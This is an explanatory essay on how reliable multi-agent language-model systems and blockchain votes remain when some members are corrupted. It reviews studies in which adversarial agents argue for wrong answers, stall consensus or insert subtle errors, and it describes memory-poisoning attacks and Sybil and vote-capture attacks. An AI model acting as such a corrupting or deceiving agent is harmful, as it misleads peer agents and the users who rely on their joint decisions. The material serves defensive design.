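In Berdoz and colleagues' game, each honest agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50, and the group has to agree on one number. In each round, every agent reads a summary of the previous round, proposes a number, explains its choice to the others, and then votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds without a result. A run counts as valid consensus only if all honest agents end on the same number and one of them started with it.

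Without any adversary, only 41.6% of 600 runs reached valid consensus. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four agents to 33.3% in groups of sixteen.

These agents had no reason to prefer one number to another. A short program would solve the game in one round by making everyone adopt the first agent's number, so the failures come from the models and their prompts, not from a theoretical limit. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 75.4% of runs when the prompt didn't mention malicious agents, but in only 59.1% when the prompt included a warning that there might be some, even though there were none in either case.

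Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four adversaries to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents, so adversaries made up 11% to 33% of the group. Even one adversary sharply reduced the success rate. Most failed runs ran out of time, and the group seldom stopped on an invalid result.

The set-up probably explains much of this stalling. The adversaries were told to prevent agreement and won if the deadline passed, so they had no reason to push a particular wrong number. The stopping vote also helped them. If the adversaries never vote to stop, a group with one adversary needs six of its eight honest agents to vote to stop in the same round. A group with two adversaries needs seven, and a group with three or four needs all eight. The honest agents' prompt was also inconsistent. One line stated that *all* agents must propose the same number to win, while another required this only of the honest ones.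 An agent that took the first line literally would never vote to stop while an adversary disagreed.

The game is also harder than the one-third limit suggests, because it requires strong consensus. With 51 possible numbers and so few agents, no algorithm can guarantee strong consensus, even against one adversary. However, if the group picked one agent at random in advance and adopted its first proposal, it would succeed in eight runs out of nine with one adversary and in two out of three with four adversaries.

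### A filter that works past the limit

Anand and Pappas gave the same kind of task to 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model. They dropped the stopping vote and instead checked after a fixed number of rounds whether all honest agents held the same number. The condition n ≥ 3f + 1 allows up to seven adversaries alongside 15 honest agents. The table shows how often the honest agents agreed, with ten trials for each figure.

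| Adversaries | Corruption ratio | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 12% | 40% | 70% | 20% |
| 6 | 29% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 | 38% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Six adversaries are within the limit, yet they prevented agreement in all 30 trials, even when the agents had more time. The row for two adversaries mostly shows how noisy these figures are, since there is no obvious reason why agents should do better with 20 rounds than with 30. With ten trials, even a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 28%.

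Anand and Pappas then put a trimming filter in front of each agent, so that it saw only the middle of the list of proposals. Agreement rose to nearly 100% and stayed there past the one-third limit. (The main experiment used 30 trials for each number of adversaries.)

This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the worst possible adversary. Some adversaries were instructed to push towards 50 and others towards 0, and none were told about the filter. A filter that removes the highest and lowest values will almost certainly remove theirs. Anand and Pappas note that an adversary who proposes values inside the honest range could evade it.

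A second reason, which the paper doesn't discuss, is that every agent in the experiment broadcasts one proposal per round, so an adversary can't send different proposals to different agents. This raises the limit for trimming from one third of the agents to one half, and nine adversaries among 24 agents are well below that.

The filter itself also accounts for much of the agreement. In one test with no adversaries, Anand and Pappas set it to remove six values from each end of the range, and agreement rose from 60% to 100%. Each agent saw only two or three of the 15 proposals, all from the middle of the range, so there was little room to disagree. The filter added little in a sparser network where agents already agreed fairly reliably.

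For a task like this, it seems better to have language models only propose the numbers and ordinary code combine them, because a model asked to "move toward the bulk" of the other proposals may not do so.

### How discussion changes the corruption ratio

Agents that struggle to settle on an exact number can still agree easily in conversation. *The Social Laboratory* (2025) ran 362 debates between agents using Llama-3.2-3B, the same model that Anand and Pappas used. The agents usually ended with positions of similar meaning without being asked to reach a consensus, and seven rounds brought them closer than three did.

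This readiness to agree creates a risk that the counting rules leave out. Suppose the seven payment agents discuss a fraudulent invoice before they vote. Two are corrupted and argue for approval, while the five honest agents start out correctly opposed. If the corrupted agents persuade two of the honest ones, the group approves the invoice four to three, even though only 29% of its agents are corrupted.

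The guarantee doesn't protect the bank's money in this case. If the two persuaded agents count as honest members who made a mistake, the guarantee doesn't cover the failure. If they count as corrupted because the attacker steered their output, the group has passed the threshold.

A simple model shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each honest agent starts with the right answer, has probability c of switching to the attacker's answer in each round, and never switches back. After t rounds, a share (1 − c)ᵗ of the honest agents is still right. In a large group, the right answer keeps its majority if (1 − ρ)(1 − c)ᵗ > 1/2, which is the same as

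ρ < 1 − 1/(2(1 − c)ᵗ)

| Chance of switching in each round | Limit after one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 47.4% | 44.6% | 41.7% |
| 10% | 44.4% | 38.3% | 31.4% |
| 20% | 37.5% | 21.9% | 2.3% |

In a real discussion, agents also correct each other, which raises the limit again. But c is unlikely to stay constant, because the pressure to switch grows as more agents defend the wrong answer.

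Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, measured how well one adversary can persuade two honest agents. The adversary was given a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and argued for it over three rounds, after which a majority vote decided the group's answer. The vote's accuracy was generally between 10% and almost 40% lower than when all three agents were honest.

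Part of that loss would occur without any persuasion, because one of the three votes is now always wrong. With two options and honest agents who are independently right 80% of the time, that one vote lowers the accuracy of the majority from 89.6% to 64%. The adversary defends its wrong answer in every round, so comparing the first round with the last separates out the effect of the discussion. The table shows these changes averaged over four sets of questions, on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law.

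| Model | Change in accuracy of the vote (points) | Change in agreement with the adversary (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | −8 |
| GPT-3.5 | −24 | +36 |
| Llama 3 8B | −19 | +39 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −13 | +24 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −11 | +19 |

Four of the five models moved towards the adversary, while GPT-4o moved slightly away from it. Adding more agents or rounds did not stop the attack. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, more persuasive arguments usually made the adversary more effective.

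In many systems, a single agent listens to the others and reports to the user. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied such an agent in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*. The agent had five advisers, and up to all five argued for a wrong answer. Most models withstood one or two of these adversaries, but their accuracy fell sharply with three. Gemma3 12B was right less than 10% of the time when all five advisers were adversaries.

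This agent could have checked the arguments and did not have to follow the majority, but it still failed at about the same point as a plurality vote. Longer arguments and more capable adversaries made it perform worse, even when the adversaries were a minority. The threshold was also less sharp than in a vote. Qwen2.5 7B lost accuracy from the first adversary. On questions where the text stated the facts clearly, accuracy began to fall earlier but fell less steeply.

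### Agreement without an attacker

Honest agents can mislead each other in the same way. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of one model debate difficult questions in mathematics, science and related subjects for three rounds. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Agents adopted the group's most common answer in up to 85.5% of cases, and agreement within a team reached 90.1%.

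Adopting the most common answer is sensible if that answer is usually right, but Bertalanič and Fortuna also found that reading other agents' reasoning made agents abandon correct answers in up to 70% of cases, depending on the model and task. On up to 32.3% of questions, at least one agent had produced the correct answer but the final vote did not select it. Agents conformed strongly even when they saw the answers of only two others.

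When the same agents reviewed their own answers without seeing anyone else's, they did at least as well as in the debate, which used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. *Talk Isn’t Always Cheap* (2025) likewise found that accuracy can fall during a debate, even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones.

However, agents sometimes change their answers even when they reconsider alone. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) asked five GPT-4o agents thousands of questions and examined about a thousand on which they disagreed, which gave 5,200 agent-question pairs. The agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone in only 3,277 of these pairs (63%). A study that attributes every change to the other agents will therefore overestimate their influence.

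Longer debates widen the gap in agreement between discussion and solitary reflection. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), 94% to 99% of the groups that disagreed at first were unanimous after twelve rounds of debate, compared with about 36% when agents only reflected on their own answers. Among groups of three that began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, 73% to 83% settled on the initial majority's answer. Wrong unanimous answers also came most often from the initial majority.

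A vote after such a debate therefore contains little more information than a vote before it. If three agents split two to one and the minority then gives in, the vote becomes three to zero without any new evidence, and an observer who sees only the final count will be too confident.

An agent that switches to its peers' answer may still retain its original one internally. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni (2026) showed agents scripted peers that all gave the same wrong answer to a two-step question, such as naming the capital of the country where someone was born, which requires first identifying the country. Ni tested four models with the agent's earlier answer hidden. In all four, the internal activity of agents that gave in still contained the intermediate fact behind their original answer.

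How often agents give in can depend on details of the prompt. One small Qwen model yielded on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer, and on 89% when Ni hid that answer. A designer who wants independent votes could, for example, always show agents their first answers or record the votes before the discussion starts.

Influence in a discussion also doesn't depend on accuracy. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, Grok-4.20 was among the least accurate of three models and changed its own verdict in only 1.3% of cases, yet it persuaded another model 324 times. An honest agent that rarely changes its verdict can thus affect a group much as a corrupted one does.

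### The jump to a biased consensus

Discussion can also turn a slight preference into a consensus. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, describes this with a model that physicists developed for magnets, in which each atom tends to align with its neighbours. Suppose agents repeatedly choose between two options. Let m be the share of agents that choose the first option minus the share that choose the second. The model has four other variables:

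- k is the number of other agents whose choices each agent sees.
- λ is *conformity*, the strength with which each visible choice pulls on an agent.
- b is the agents' own preference for the first option.
- T is the *sampling temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its output.

From one round to the next, m changes on average according to

m(t + 1) = tanh((λk·m(t) + b)/T)

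The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1 and hardly changes small numbers. If agents have no preference of their own, each round therefore multiplies a small lead by about λk/T. The lead shrinks if this factor is below 1 and grows if it is above 1, so the critical level is

λk/T = 1

Suppose 52% of a large group choose the first option, and b = 0. With a factor of 2, the share rises to 54%, 58%, 65%, 77%, 90% and 96% over the next six rounds. With a factor of 0.8, it falls to about 50.5% over the same six rounds.

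If the agents already prefer one option, this gets worse, even below the critical level. If agents choose the first option 52.5% of the time when alone, a factor of 0.8 raises that share to about 61% in the group. Chance variation in small groups blurs the jump further, so Okawa expects the change around the critical level to be gradual rather than sudden.

The critical level applies even when no member is corrupted, so it is not a corruption ratio. It also suggests that larger groups are at greater risk when every member sees all the others. With λ = 0.15 and T = 1, a group of seven is just below the critical level and a group of eight is just above it. In the number game, however, larger groups agreed less often. The two results may be compatible, because choosing between two options does not require agents to coordinate on an exact value, and Okawa's debates had no stopping vote.

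Okawa tested the prediction on eleven language models from five families. In one task, agents chose between two meaningless symbols, and in the other, they assigned jobs to a woman's or a man's name. Neither task has a correct answer, so any lasting consensus shows a bias. At low temperatures, even a weak preference became a nearly unanimous choice within a few rounds. Higher temperatures suppressed this effect smoothly, as the theoretical model predicts for small groups.

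Temperature is an ambiguous test of mutual influence, however, because it also affects agents that never communicate. An agent that picks an option 60% of the time at temperature 1 picks it 98% of the time at temperature 0.1. Ten such agents would nearly all agree without debate. Okawa's other experiments are better evidence. For instance, consensus weakened when agents saw fewer of the others' choices.

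The estimates of λ raise a similar doubt. They were negative for the GPT models, which means that agents tended to move away from the others' choices. With a negative λ, the theoretical model predicts no self-reinforcing consensus, yet GPT-4.1 Nano agents reached a biased consensus at low temperatures. Individual preference probably explains part of that result.

The effect also appeared in more realistic tasks. Ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents that discussed an investment portfolio settled on a large share of American stocks when the temperature was low. GPT-3.5 agents that judged models' answers came to favour those written by GPT-3.5. In both cases the biased consensus came with worse performance. Mixing agents with different temperatures reduced the bias, and mixing different models also reduced it in the task of choosing between symbols.

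### Committed minorities

Sociologists have long studied how a small group that never changes its behaviour can overturn a custom. The *critical mass* is the smallest share of the population that can do so. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studies this in groups of 24 language-model agents. At each step, two randomly chosen agents pick a name from a list, and both gain points if the names match. Agents remember only their last five encounters and don't know that they belong to a larger group.

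The groups nevertheless settled on one shared name, usually within 15 rounds, and groups of up to 200 agents also did. They settled on some names more often than others, even when individual agents showed no preference in their first choice. This bias came from how agents reacted to their early successes and failures.

Once a group had a convention, the researchers added agents that always used a different name. The group settled into a mixture of the two names if the added agents were below the critical mass, and everyone switched to the new name if they were above it.

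A simplified version shows why there is a tipping point. Suppose each ordinary agent uses whichever name most of its last five partners used, and a share ρ of the population always uses the new name. If x is the share of all agents currently using it, the next share is

ρ + (1 − ρ)·P(x)

where P(x) is the probability that at least three of five random partners use the new name. When ρ is 15%, x settles at about 20%, so hardly any ordinary agents switch. When ρ is 17%, x keeps growing until everyone has switched. The critical mass in this example is about 16.5%, because from that point on each convert helps to produce the next.

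Ashery and colleagues cite other theoretical models with critical masses between 10% and 40%, and an experiment with people that found 25%. For language models, the critical mass of committed agents varied with both the model and the convention. It took a larger minority to displace a name that groups tended to adopt anyway than to displace a less favoured one.

These results concern conventions, where both names are equally good and an agent gains by copying the others. They are more relevant to matters that agents settle by custom, such as which supplier to call first, than to problems with a correct answer. They don't show, for example, that a quarter of a panel could make the rest get a mathematics problem wrong.

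### Which teams lose least

In teams whose agents have different roles, which agent is faulty can matter more than how many are. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared six existing systems, each with two to five agents. They made one agent faulty, either by rewriting its instructions or by inserting errors into its messages, and measured the effect on programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation.

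| Structure | How agents communicate | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Several agents discuss a problem and report to one above them | 5.5% |
| Flat | All agents talk to each other as equals | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of a hierarchy to the agent at the top, which sees several answers to the same problem and can reject a bad one. In a chain, only one agent does each step, so an error passes down the chain unless a later agent notices it.

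The comparison favours hierarchies because the faulty agent was never the one that produced the final result. In a debate with a judge, for example, one of the debaters was faulty and the judge was honest. A corrupted judge could presumably ignore both debaters, much as a corrupted server could ignore the votes it counts.

The comparison also included only two systems of each kind, and they differed in more than structure. One linear system and one flat system did only programming, where faulty agents reduced performance most, by an average of 22.6%, compared with 4.7% for translation. Both hierarchical systems did all four tasks. The ranking was the same for both models and both ways of introducing errors, but its cause is less certain.

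Two defences helped the most vulnerable linear and flat systems. One was an instruction to every agent to challenge the messages it received, and the other was an added inspector that reviewed and corrected messages. Together, they recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance. In a few cases, inserted errors improved a team's results.

### How much depends on older models

Most of this evidence comes from small or older models. The number games used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the persuasion and team experiments mainly used models from 2023 to 2025. A brief search found no study that repeated the number game with frontier models from 2026.

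The closest experiment is *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), which covers six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents play a coordination game in which corrupted agents announce a cooperative move but then make a selfish one. This tests whether the others keep trusting a member whose actions contradict its words. It doesn't show whether newer models can agree on a number.

Better models may be harder to persuade, as GPT-4o was. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length before answering hold on to their initial beliefs more firmly. But such a model became much more persuasive when others could read its reasoning, which would also help a corrupted agent. Ko and colleagues found that a reasoning model making the final decision was similarly vulnerable to adversarial advisers.

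More capable models can also do more damage when corrupted. When Huang and colleagues rewrote an agent's instructions to make it introduce subtle errors, performance fell by 11.4% in teams running GPT-3.5 and by 18.2% in teams running GPT-4o. GPT-4o followed the harmful instructions more reliably than GPT-3.5, which often lost track of them.

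## When can a stated threshold be trusted in a working system?

In the experiments on language models, researchers chose the members, decided how many to corrupt and counted every vote. In a working system, strangers may join, members may not vote, and the operator does not know how many members are corrupted (f). A stated threshold depends on assumptions about all three, and a group can fail far below that threshold if any of them is wrong.

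### One person with many accounts

A corruption threshold gives little protection if one person can join as several members. In a *Sybil attack*, which John Douceur described in 2002, an attacker creates many false identities and votes with all of them. Suppose the bank's server gives one vote to every registered account, and the attacker who controls two of the seven payment agents opens four more accounts. Corrupted votes then outnumber honest ones six to five. If the agents instead reach agreement by unsigned messages, one extra account is enough to exceed the one-third threshold, because three of the eight members are then corrupted.

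Signatures don't solve this problem, because they link messages to keys without showing whether two keys belong to different people. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) studies Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events and outsiders propose how each bet should be settled. In one class of its markets, 87 blockchain addresses made 13,707 proposals in September 2025. One address made 66% of them, and the top five made 85%. These figures may understate the concentration, because one owner can use several addresses.

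An operator can check identities or admit members by invitation, but someone then has to be trusted with the list. The standards for doing this with software agents are new. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts 13 proposed Ethereum standards written for AI agents, of which two are final. Some create registers that give each agent a permanent identity. This makes impersonation harder, but one owner can still enter a hundred agents in a register that accepts anyone.

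Public blockchains mostly count an expensive resource, either computing power or deposited coins (*stake*), instead of counting members, so ρ means the corrupted share of that resource. An attacker who splits 10% of the computing power among a thousand accounts still has 10%.

### Buying or renting a majority

Bitcoin counts computing power through *proof of work*. Computers called miners compete to solve a puzzle, and the winner adds the next block of transactions and collects a reward. A miner's chance of winning is proportional to its computing power. Honest miners build on the longest chain of blocks they have received (strictly, the one that took the most work).

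A miner with more than half of the power can secretly build a chain that eventually overtakes the public one. It pays an exchange on the public chain, withdraws the value in another currency, and then publishes its longer chain, in which the payment never happened. If the attacker has a share α of the power and starts z blocks behind, it catches up with probability

(α/(1 − α))^z

when α is below one half, and with certainty otherwise. From six blocks behind, an attacker with 30% of the power succeeds about 0.6% of the time, and one with 45% succeeds about 30% of the time. Below one half, the attack is therefore unreliable rather than impossible.

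In January 2019 somebody carried out this attack on Ethereum Classic, a small blockchain that had split from Ethereum. The exchange Coinbase found 15 cases where a longer chain had replaced recent blocks. Twelve of them included coins spent twice, worth about $1.1 million in total.

Small chains are vulnerable because the threshold applies only to the computing power mining that chain, and much more may exist elsewhere. Ethereum Classic, for example, used essentially the same puzzle as Ethereum, which had far more miners. If a small chain has a twentieth of the power of a large one with the same puzzle, miners with slightly more than 5% of the large chain's power could take over the small chain by switching to it for a few hours.

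Miners can also gain from breaking the rules without a majority. Eyal and Sirer (2013), in *Majority is not Enough*, showed how a group, or *pool*, can earn more than its fair share of the rewards through *selfish mining*:

1. The pool finds a block, keeps it secret and starts work on the next one, while the other miners still work on the old chain.
2. If the others find a block when the pool is one ahead, the pool publishes its own at once. The network then has two rival chains of equal length, and the next block decides between them.
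3. If the pool gets two ahead and the others then find a block, the pool publishes everything. Its chain is longer by one, so the others' work is wasted.

Both sides waste some work, but above a certain size the pool wastes a smaller share of its own. That size depends on γ, the share of honest miners who build on the pool's block when the chains are tied. Selfish mining pays when the pool's share of the power is above

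(1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ)

The threshold is one third if γ = 0, one quarter if γ = 1/2, and falls to zero as γ approaches 1. With γ = 0, a pool with 40% of the power earns about 48% of the rewards.

Eyal and Sirer proposed that honest miners choose at random between tied chains. This sets γ, the share of honest mining power that builds on a selfish pool's chain in a tie, to one half, and protects against pools with less than a quarter of the total mining power. They also argued that rational miners would join a profitable selfish pool until it had a majority. Bitcoin therefore has at least two thresholds: one half for protecting the transaction history from an attacker who can outpace everyone else, and one quarter, with their change, for preserving miners' incentive to stay honest.

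Stake has a different weakness, because whoever holds the coins can vote with them. Xia and colleagues mention known risks of a governance takeover on three stake-based chains, EOSIO, Steem and TRON. In March 2020, several exchanges used their customers' deposits to vote on Steem, which helped the new owner of the company behind Steem replace the elected block producers.

### Votes that nobody casts

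The one-half threshold for counting assumes that all honest members vote. Suppose corrupted members hold a share ρ of all the weight and always vote, while only a share v of the honest weight takes part. The corrupted side wins a vote between two answers when ρ > v(1 − ρ), even if every honest vote is correct. This is the same as

ρ > v/(1 + v)

| Honest weight that votes | Corrupted share of all weight that can decide |
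|---|---|
| 100% | more than 50% |
| 50% | more than 33.3% |
| 20% | more than 16.7% |
| 10% | more than 9.1% |

A designer can measure the quorum against all voting weight, so that absent members in effect vote against every change. But this lets corrupted members block a decision with even fewer votes.

The best-known dispute about such a vote concerns Polymarket. When somebody challenges a proposed settlement there, holders of a token issued by UMA, a separate project, vote on the answer. Their votes are weighted by how many tokens they have *staked*, or locked up for voting. *DVM 2.0*, UMA's documentation for the voting system, describes two quorums. At least 5 million tokens must vote, and a set share of all staked tokens must agree. That share was one half in March 2025, and UMA has since raised it to 65%.

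That month, a market with about $7 million in trading volume let people bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Donald Trump before April. CoinDesk (2025) reported that the implied probability of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although no official agreement existed. Somebody had proposed "yes", others had challenged it, and the token vote confirmed it. Polymarket said the result contradicted its clarification of the question, but refused refunds.

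Reports differ on how much of the vote one person controlled. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, repeated a social media claim that a single large holder had cast 5 million tokens, or 25% of the votes, through three accounts. CoinDesk's *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025) used blockchain records to identify about 1.3 million tokens in one wallet, BornTooLate.eth, which made it one of the five largest stakers. Both could be true if the same person owned other wallets, but the records don't show who owns each wallet, so the 25% figure is unverified.

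Neither figure is a majority. If 5 million tokens were 25% of the votes, about 20 million tokens voted, and the wallet that CoinDesk traced had about 6.5% of them. "Yes" needed at least 10 million votes to pass, so other holders must have supplied at least half of the "yes" votes. Some of UMA's supporters deny that there was an attack. The case is better evidence of how few tokens can settle a question. UMA issued 100 million tokens at its launch in 2020, so 10 million is at most a tenth of the total. Most tokens aren't staked, though most of the staked ones do vote.

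Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, warn that a few holders could sway outcomes if voting power is concentrated or few people take part. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralized prediction markets, the top five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and the top 13 more than 65%. The survey also notes that voters who expect to gain by siding with the majority may vote for the likely winning answer even if it is wrong, so an influential holder can sway more votes than it owns.

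The votes usually seem to follow the public evidence. Wen and colleagues gave 259 disputed questions to language models with web access, and the best model agreed with UMA's final answer on 89.6% of them. This measures agreement with the vote, not whether the vote was correct. The researchers told the models to use only information from before the vote, but the models may have seen some later reports.

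### When the prize is larger than the stake

When votes are weighted by stake, the threshold's security depends on how much it costs to buy enough votes. UMA's *Governance* page states the guarantee as a requirement that buying 65% of the tokens cost more than an attacker could gain. Because this condition depends on prices, it can fail overnight even if no new members are corrupted.

In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the possible gain from controlling a vote with the value of the tokens needed to control it, for 3,029 challenged Polymarket markets. They used the money at stake in each market to estimate the gain. The estimated gain exceeded the value of the tokens in 24 markets (0.8%).

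An attack can be profitable even when the tokens cost more than the prize, because the attacker still owns the tokens afterwards and loses only as much as the vote lowers their price. CoinDesk estimated that the 1.3 million tokens in the Ukraine case would have cost over 2 million dollars, while the market's largest winner made just over 55,000. A 3% fall in the token's price would have cost the voter about 60,000 dollars, and a slightly smaller fall would have cost less than the winner's profit. *SoK* adds that if attacks depress the price, each one makes the next cheaper.

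Liu and colleagues propose that voters lock up stake for each disputed market and lose it if a second reviewer finds that they backed a false answer. Under a 65% rule, voters would have to commit at least $1 million to remove a possible gain of $650,000. In simulations based on past markets, rewards of about $120 attracted enough voters in 99% of the markets that had enough stake, assuming that checking the answer costs a voter about $1. The penalty works only if the second reviewer is honest and the question has a clear answer, so the proposal still relies on a trusted party, though less often.

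### Panels drawn at random

Large systems often let a small random panel decide, because asking everyone would take too long. If a share α of a large population is corrupted, the number of corrupted members on a panel of K follows a binomial distribution. For odd K, the probability that they form a majority is

Σ C(K, k) · α^k · (1 − α)^(K − k)

where k runs from (K + 1)/2 to K, and C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of K.

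| Corrupted share of the population | Panel of 5 | Panel of 21 | Panel of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16.3% | 2.6% | 0.0013% |
| 45% | 40.7% | 32.1% | 15.6% |
| 49% | 48.1% | 46.3% | 42.0% |

When 30% of the population is corrupted, well below the one-half threshold, about one in six five-member panels still has a corrupted majority. Increasing the panel size reduces this risk quickly at 30% but very slowly near one half. To bring the risk down to 1%, a panel needs about 535 members when the corrupted share α is 45% and about 13,500 when it is 49%.

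These are risks for a single panel. If a system draws a new panel of 21 for each of 100 decisions and α is 30%, the chance that at least one panel has a corrupted majority is about 93%. An attacker who needs only one large fraudulent payment can wait for such a panel to approve it.

The guarantee fails more often for panels whose members must agree by unsigned messages, because corrupting a third of the panel is enough to break it. With α at 30%, a panel of 100 has 34 or more corrupted members about 22% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% of the time with α at 20%. The corrupted share of the population therefore has to be well below the threshold for panels to stay below it reliably.

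The attacker must also have no influence over the draw. If it can discard a panel and draw again, it gets a 21-member panel with a corrupted majority after about 38 attempts on average. Systems that pick panels with a random number therefore need one that no member can predict or veto.

### Questions without a clear answer

*Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (Lago, Castellana and Nemše, 2026) shows that when honest members disagree, a panel can fail with far fewer corrupted members than the majority required in the cases so far. The paper's panel members are evaluators, such as language models, that vote on whether to accept a proposed answer. The *clarity* of a question is the distance between the share of honest evaluators who would accept the answer and the share needed to accept it.

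Suppose a panel decides by majority vote, a fraction a of honest evaluators supports the option most of them favour, and a random fraction α of the population is corrupted and votes against it. If the panel is large, that option loses its majority when α exceeds (2a − 1)/(2a). The tipping ratio for honest mistakes has the same formula, but here it applies even if nobody is mistaken. An attacker who can choose whom to corrupt needs only a fraction a − 1/2 of the population, all taken from evaluators who support the option.

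| Honest evaluators who favour the decision | Corrupted share that tips it, if random | If the attacker picks supporters |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 44.4% | 40% |
| 60% | 16.7% | 10% |
| 55% | 9.1% | 5% |

Past the tipping point, larger panels make a wrong outcome more likely, whether the errors come from an attacker or from honest mistakes. Lago and colleagues therefore reject a single safe percentage of corrupted members. The share a panel can tolerate depends on its size, the question and the kind of attack.

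They also ran a small pilot in which language models voted 40 times on each of 50 cases. For 47 cases, a random panel of seven of these votes would match the majority of all 40 at least 99% of the time. The number fell to 46 if an attacker changed two of the 40 votes in each case, and to 44 if it changed four. Most of the cases were clear by design, so this says little about harder workloads. (The authors work for GenLayer Labs, a company that builds such a voting system.)

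Polymarket ran a market, with over 200 million dollars in trading volume, on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. The question proved unclear when he appeared at a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and people disagreed about whether this was a suit. UMA's voters decided that it wasn't, and traders complained of manipulation, which UMA's co-founder denied. When honest people can reasonably vote either way, nobody can tell, even from a full record of the votes, whether a small bloc decided the result.

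### An attacker who waits

The binomial formula assumes that agents are corrupted before the panel is drawn. Suppose a system draws 21 members from a population of 1,000. An attacker who corrupts 300 people in advance controls the panel at most about 2.6% of the time. An *adaptive* attacker, who waits for the names and then bribes or hacks 11 of the 21, controls it every time by corrupting only 1.1% of the population.

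Designers respond by hiding the panel until it is too late to attack. In Algorand, a blockchain, members use a private lottery to find out whether they are on a panel, and publish proof of their selection with their vote. They then delete the key that signed the vote, so an attacker who takes over their computer afterwards can't sign a second, conflicting one. This works only if corrupting members takes longer than the vote. If the members are software agents that read messages from strangers, an attacker might corrupt them in one step by sending a message to every agent that could be on the panel.

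Corruption can also spread from one agent to another, as in the compromised networks that Chu describes. Suppose that in every round each corrupted agent contacts one random peer and, if that peer is honest, corrupts it with probability β. In a large group, ρ then grows by about βρ(1 − ρ) per round. With β = 0.5, a group that starts at 10% reaches 14.5%, 20.7%, 28.9%, 39.2% and 51.1% over the next five rounds. It passes one third in the fourth round and one half in the fifth. Halving β doubles the time to reach these thresholds but doesn't prevent the group from reaching them.

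Repair can keep the corrupted share of agents below a threshold. Suppose corruption spreads at rate β and the operator restores each corrupted agent to a clean state with probability μ per round. The corruption dies out if μ is at least β, and otherwise the corrupted share settles at 1 − μ/β. With β = 0.5 and μ = 0.3 it settles at 40%, which is tolerable when a trusted counter tallies the votes and honest voters are always right, but not for agreement by unsigned messages. Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov added regular restarts to a Byzantine protocol in 2000 for much the same reason. With restarts, the limit on f, the number of corrupted agents, has to hold only between restarts rather than for the whole life of the system.

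Restarting a language-model agent helps only if it removes the corruption. Chu describes how a planted document can alter an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated task weeks later. He cites MINJA, an attack on agents' memory with an injection success rate of 98.2%. An operator who restarts the agent but keeps its memory may leave the corruption in place.

### Guessing f too low or too high

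Designers have to guess f, the number of corrupted members, because nobody can observe it directly. Suppose 16 members agree by quorum without a trusted counter. A designer who expects at most two corrupted members may choose a quorum of 10. Any two quorums then share at least four members, so four corrupted members can produce two contradictory decisions. A designer who expects up to five must choose a quorum of 11, and then it takes six corrupted members either to contradict a decision or to block one. The smaller quorum requires one fewer vote per decision, but it doesn't prevent contradictory decisions if four or five members are corrupted.

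Overestimating the number of corrupted members also causes problems. A system needs at least 16 members to tolerate five Byzantine ones, compared with seven to tolerate two, and more members means more messages. A very high quorum lets a few members block decisions, and a trimming filter set too high discards honest values, as it did in Anand and Pappas's test without adversaries.

For estimates, though, assuming too few corrupted members does much more harm than assuming too many. When two of the seven repair estimates were 1,000 dollars, removing only one value from each end gave about 217 dollars instead of about 22. If none of the seven is corrupted and the designer removes three from each end anyway, only the median is left. With normally distributed errors, its typical error is about 21% larger than that of the mean. A moderate overestimate of the number of corrupted members is usually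 the less harmful mistake when the result is a number or when members are easy to add. It is harder to justify when a stalled decision does as much damage as a false one.

### Testing for joint failure

Honest members can fail together, as they did on Holesky, so He and Yu's quorum conditions also limit how many of them may endorse the same falsehood. A designer has to measure that number by testing the whole panel together.

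If the panel fails jointly on a share r of questions, N independent test questions reveal no joint failure with probability (1 − r)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives roughly

r = 3/N

If a panel passes N tests without a joint failure, the designer can say with 95% confidence that the true joint-failure rate is below about 3/N. A limit of 1% therefore takes about 300 tests, and a limit of 0.1% about 3,000. One joint failure during testing raises the limit to about 4.7/N, or about 1.6% for 300 tests. Small tests provide little evidence about rare failures. For example, a panel with a common-cause error on 5% of questions has a 36% chance of passing 20 tests without showing it.

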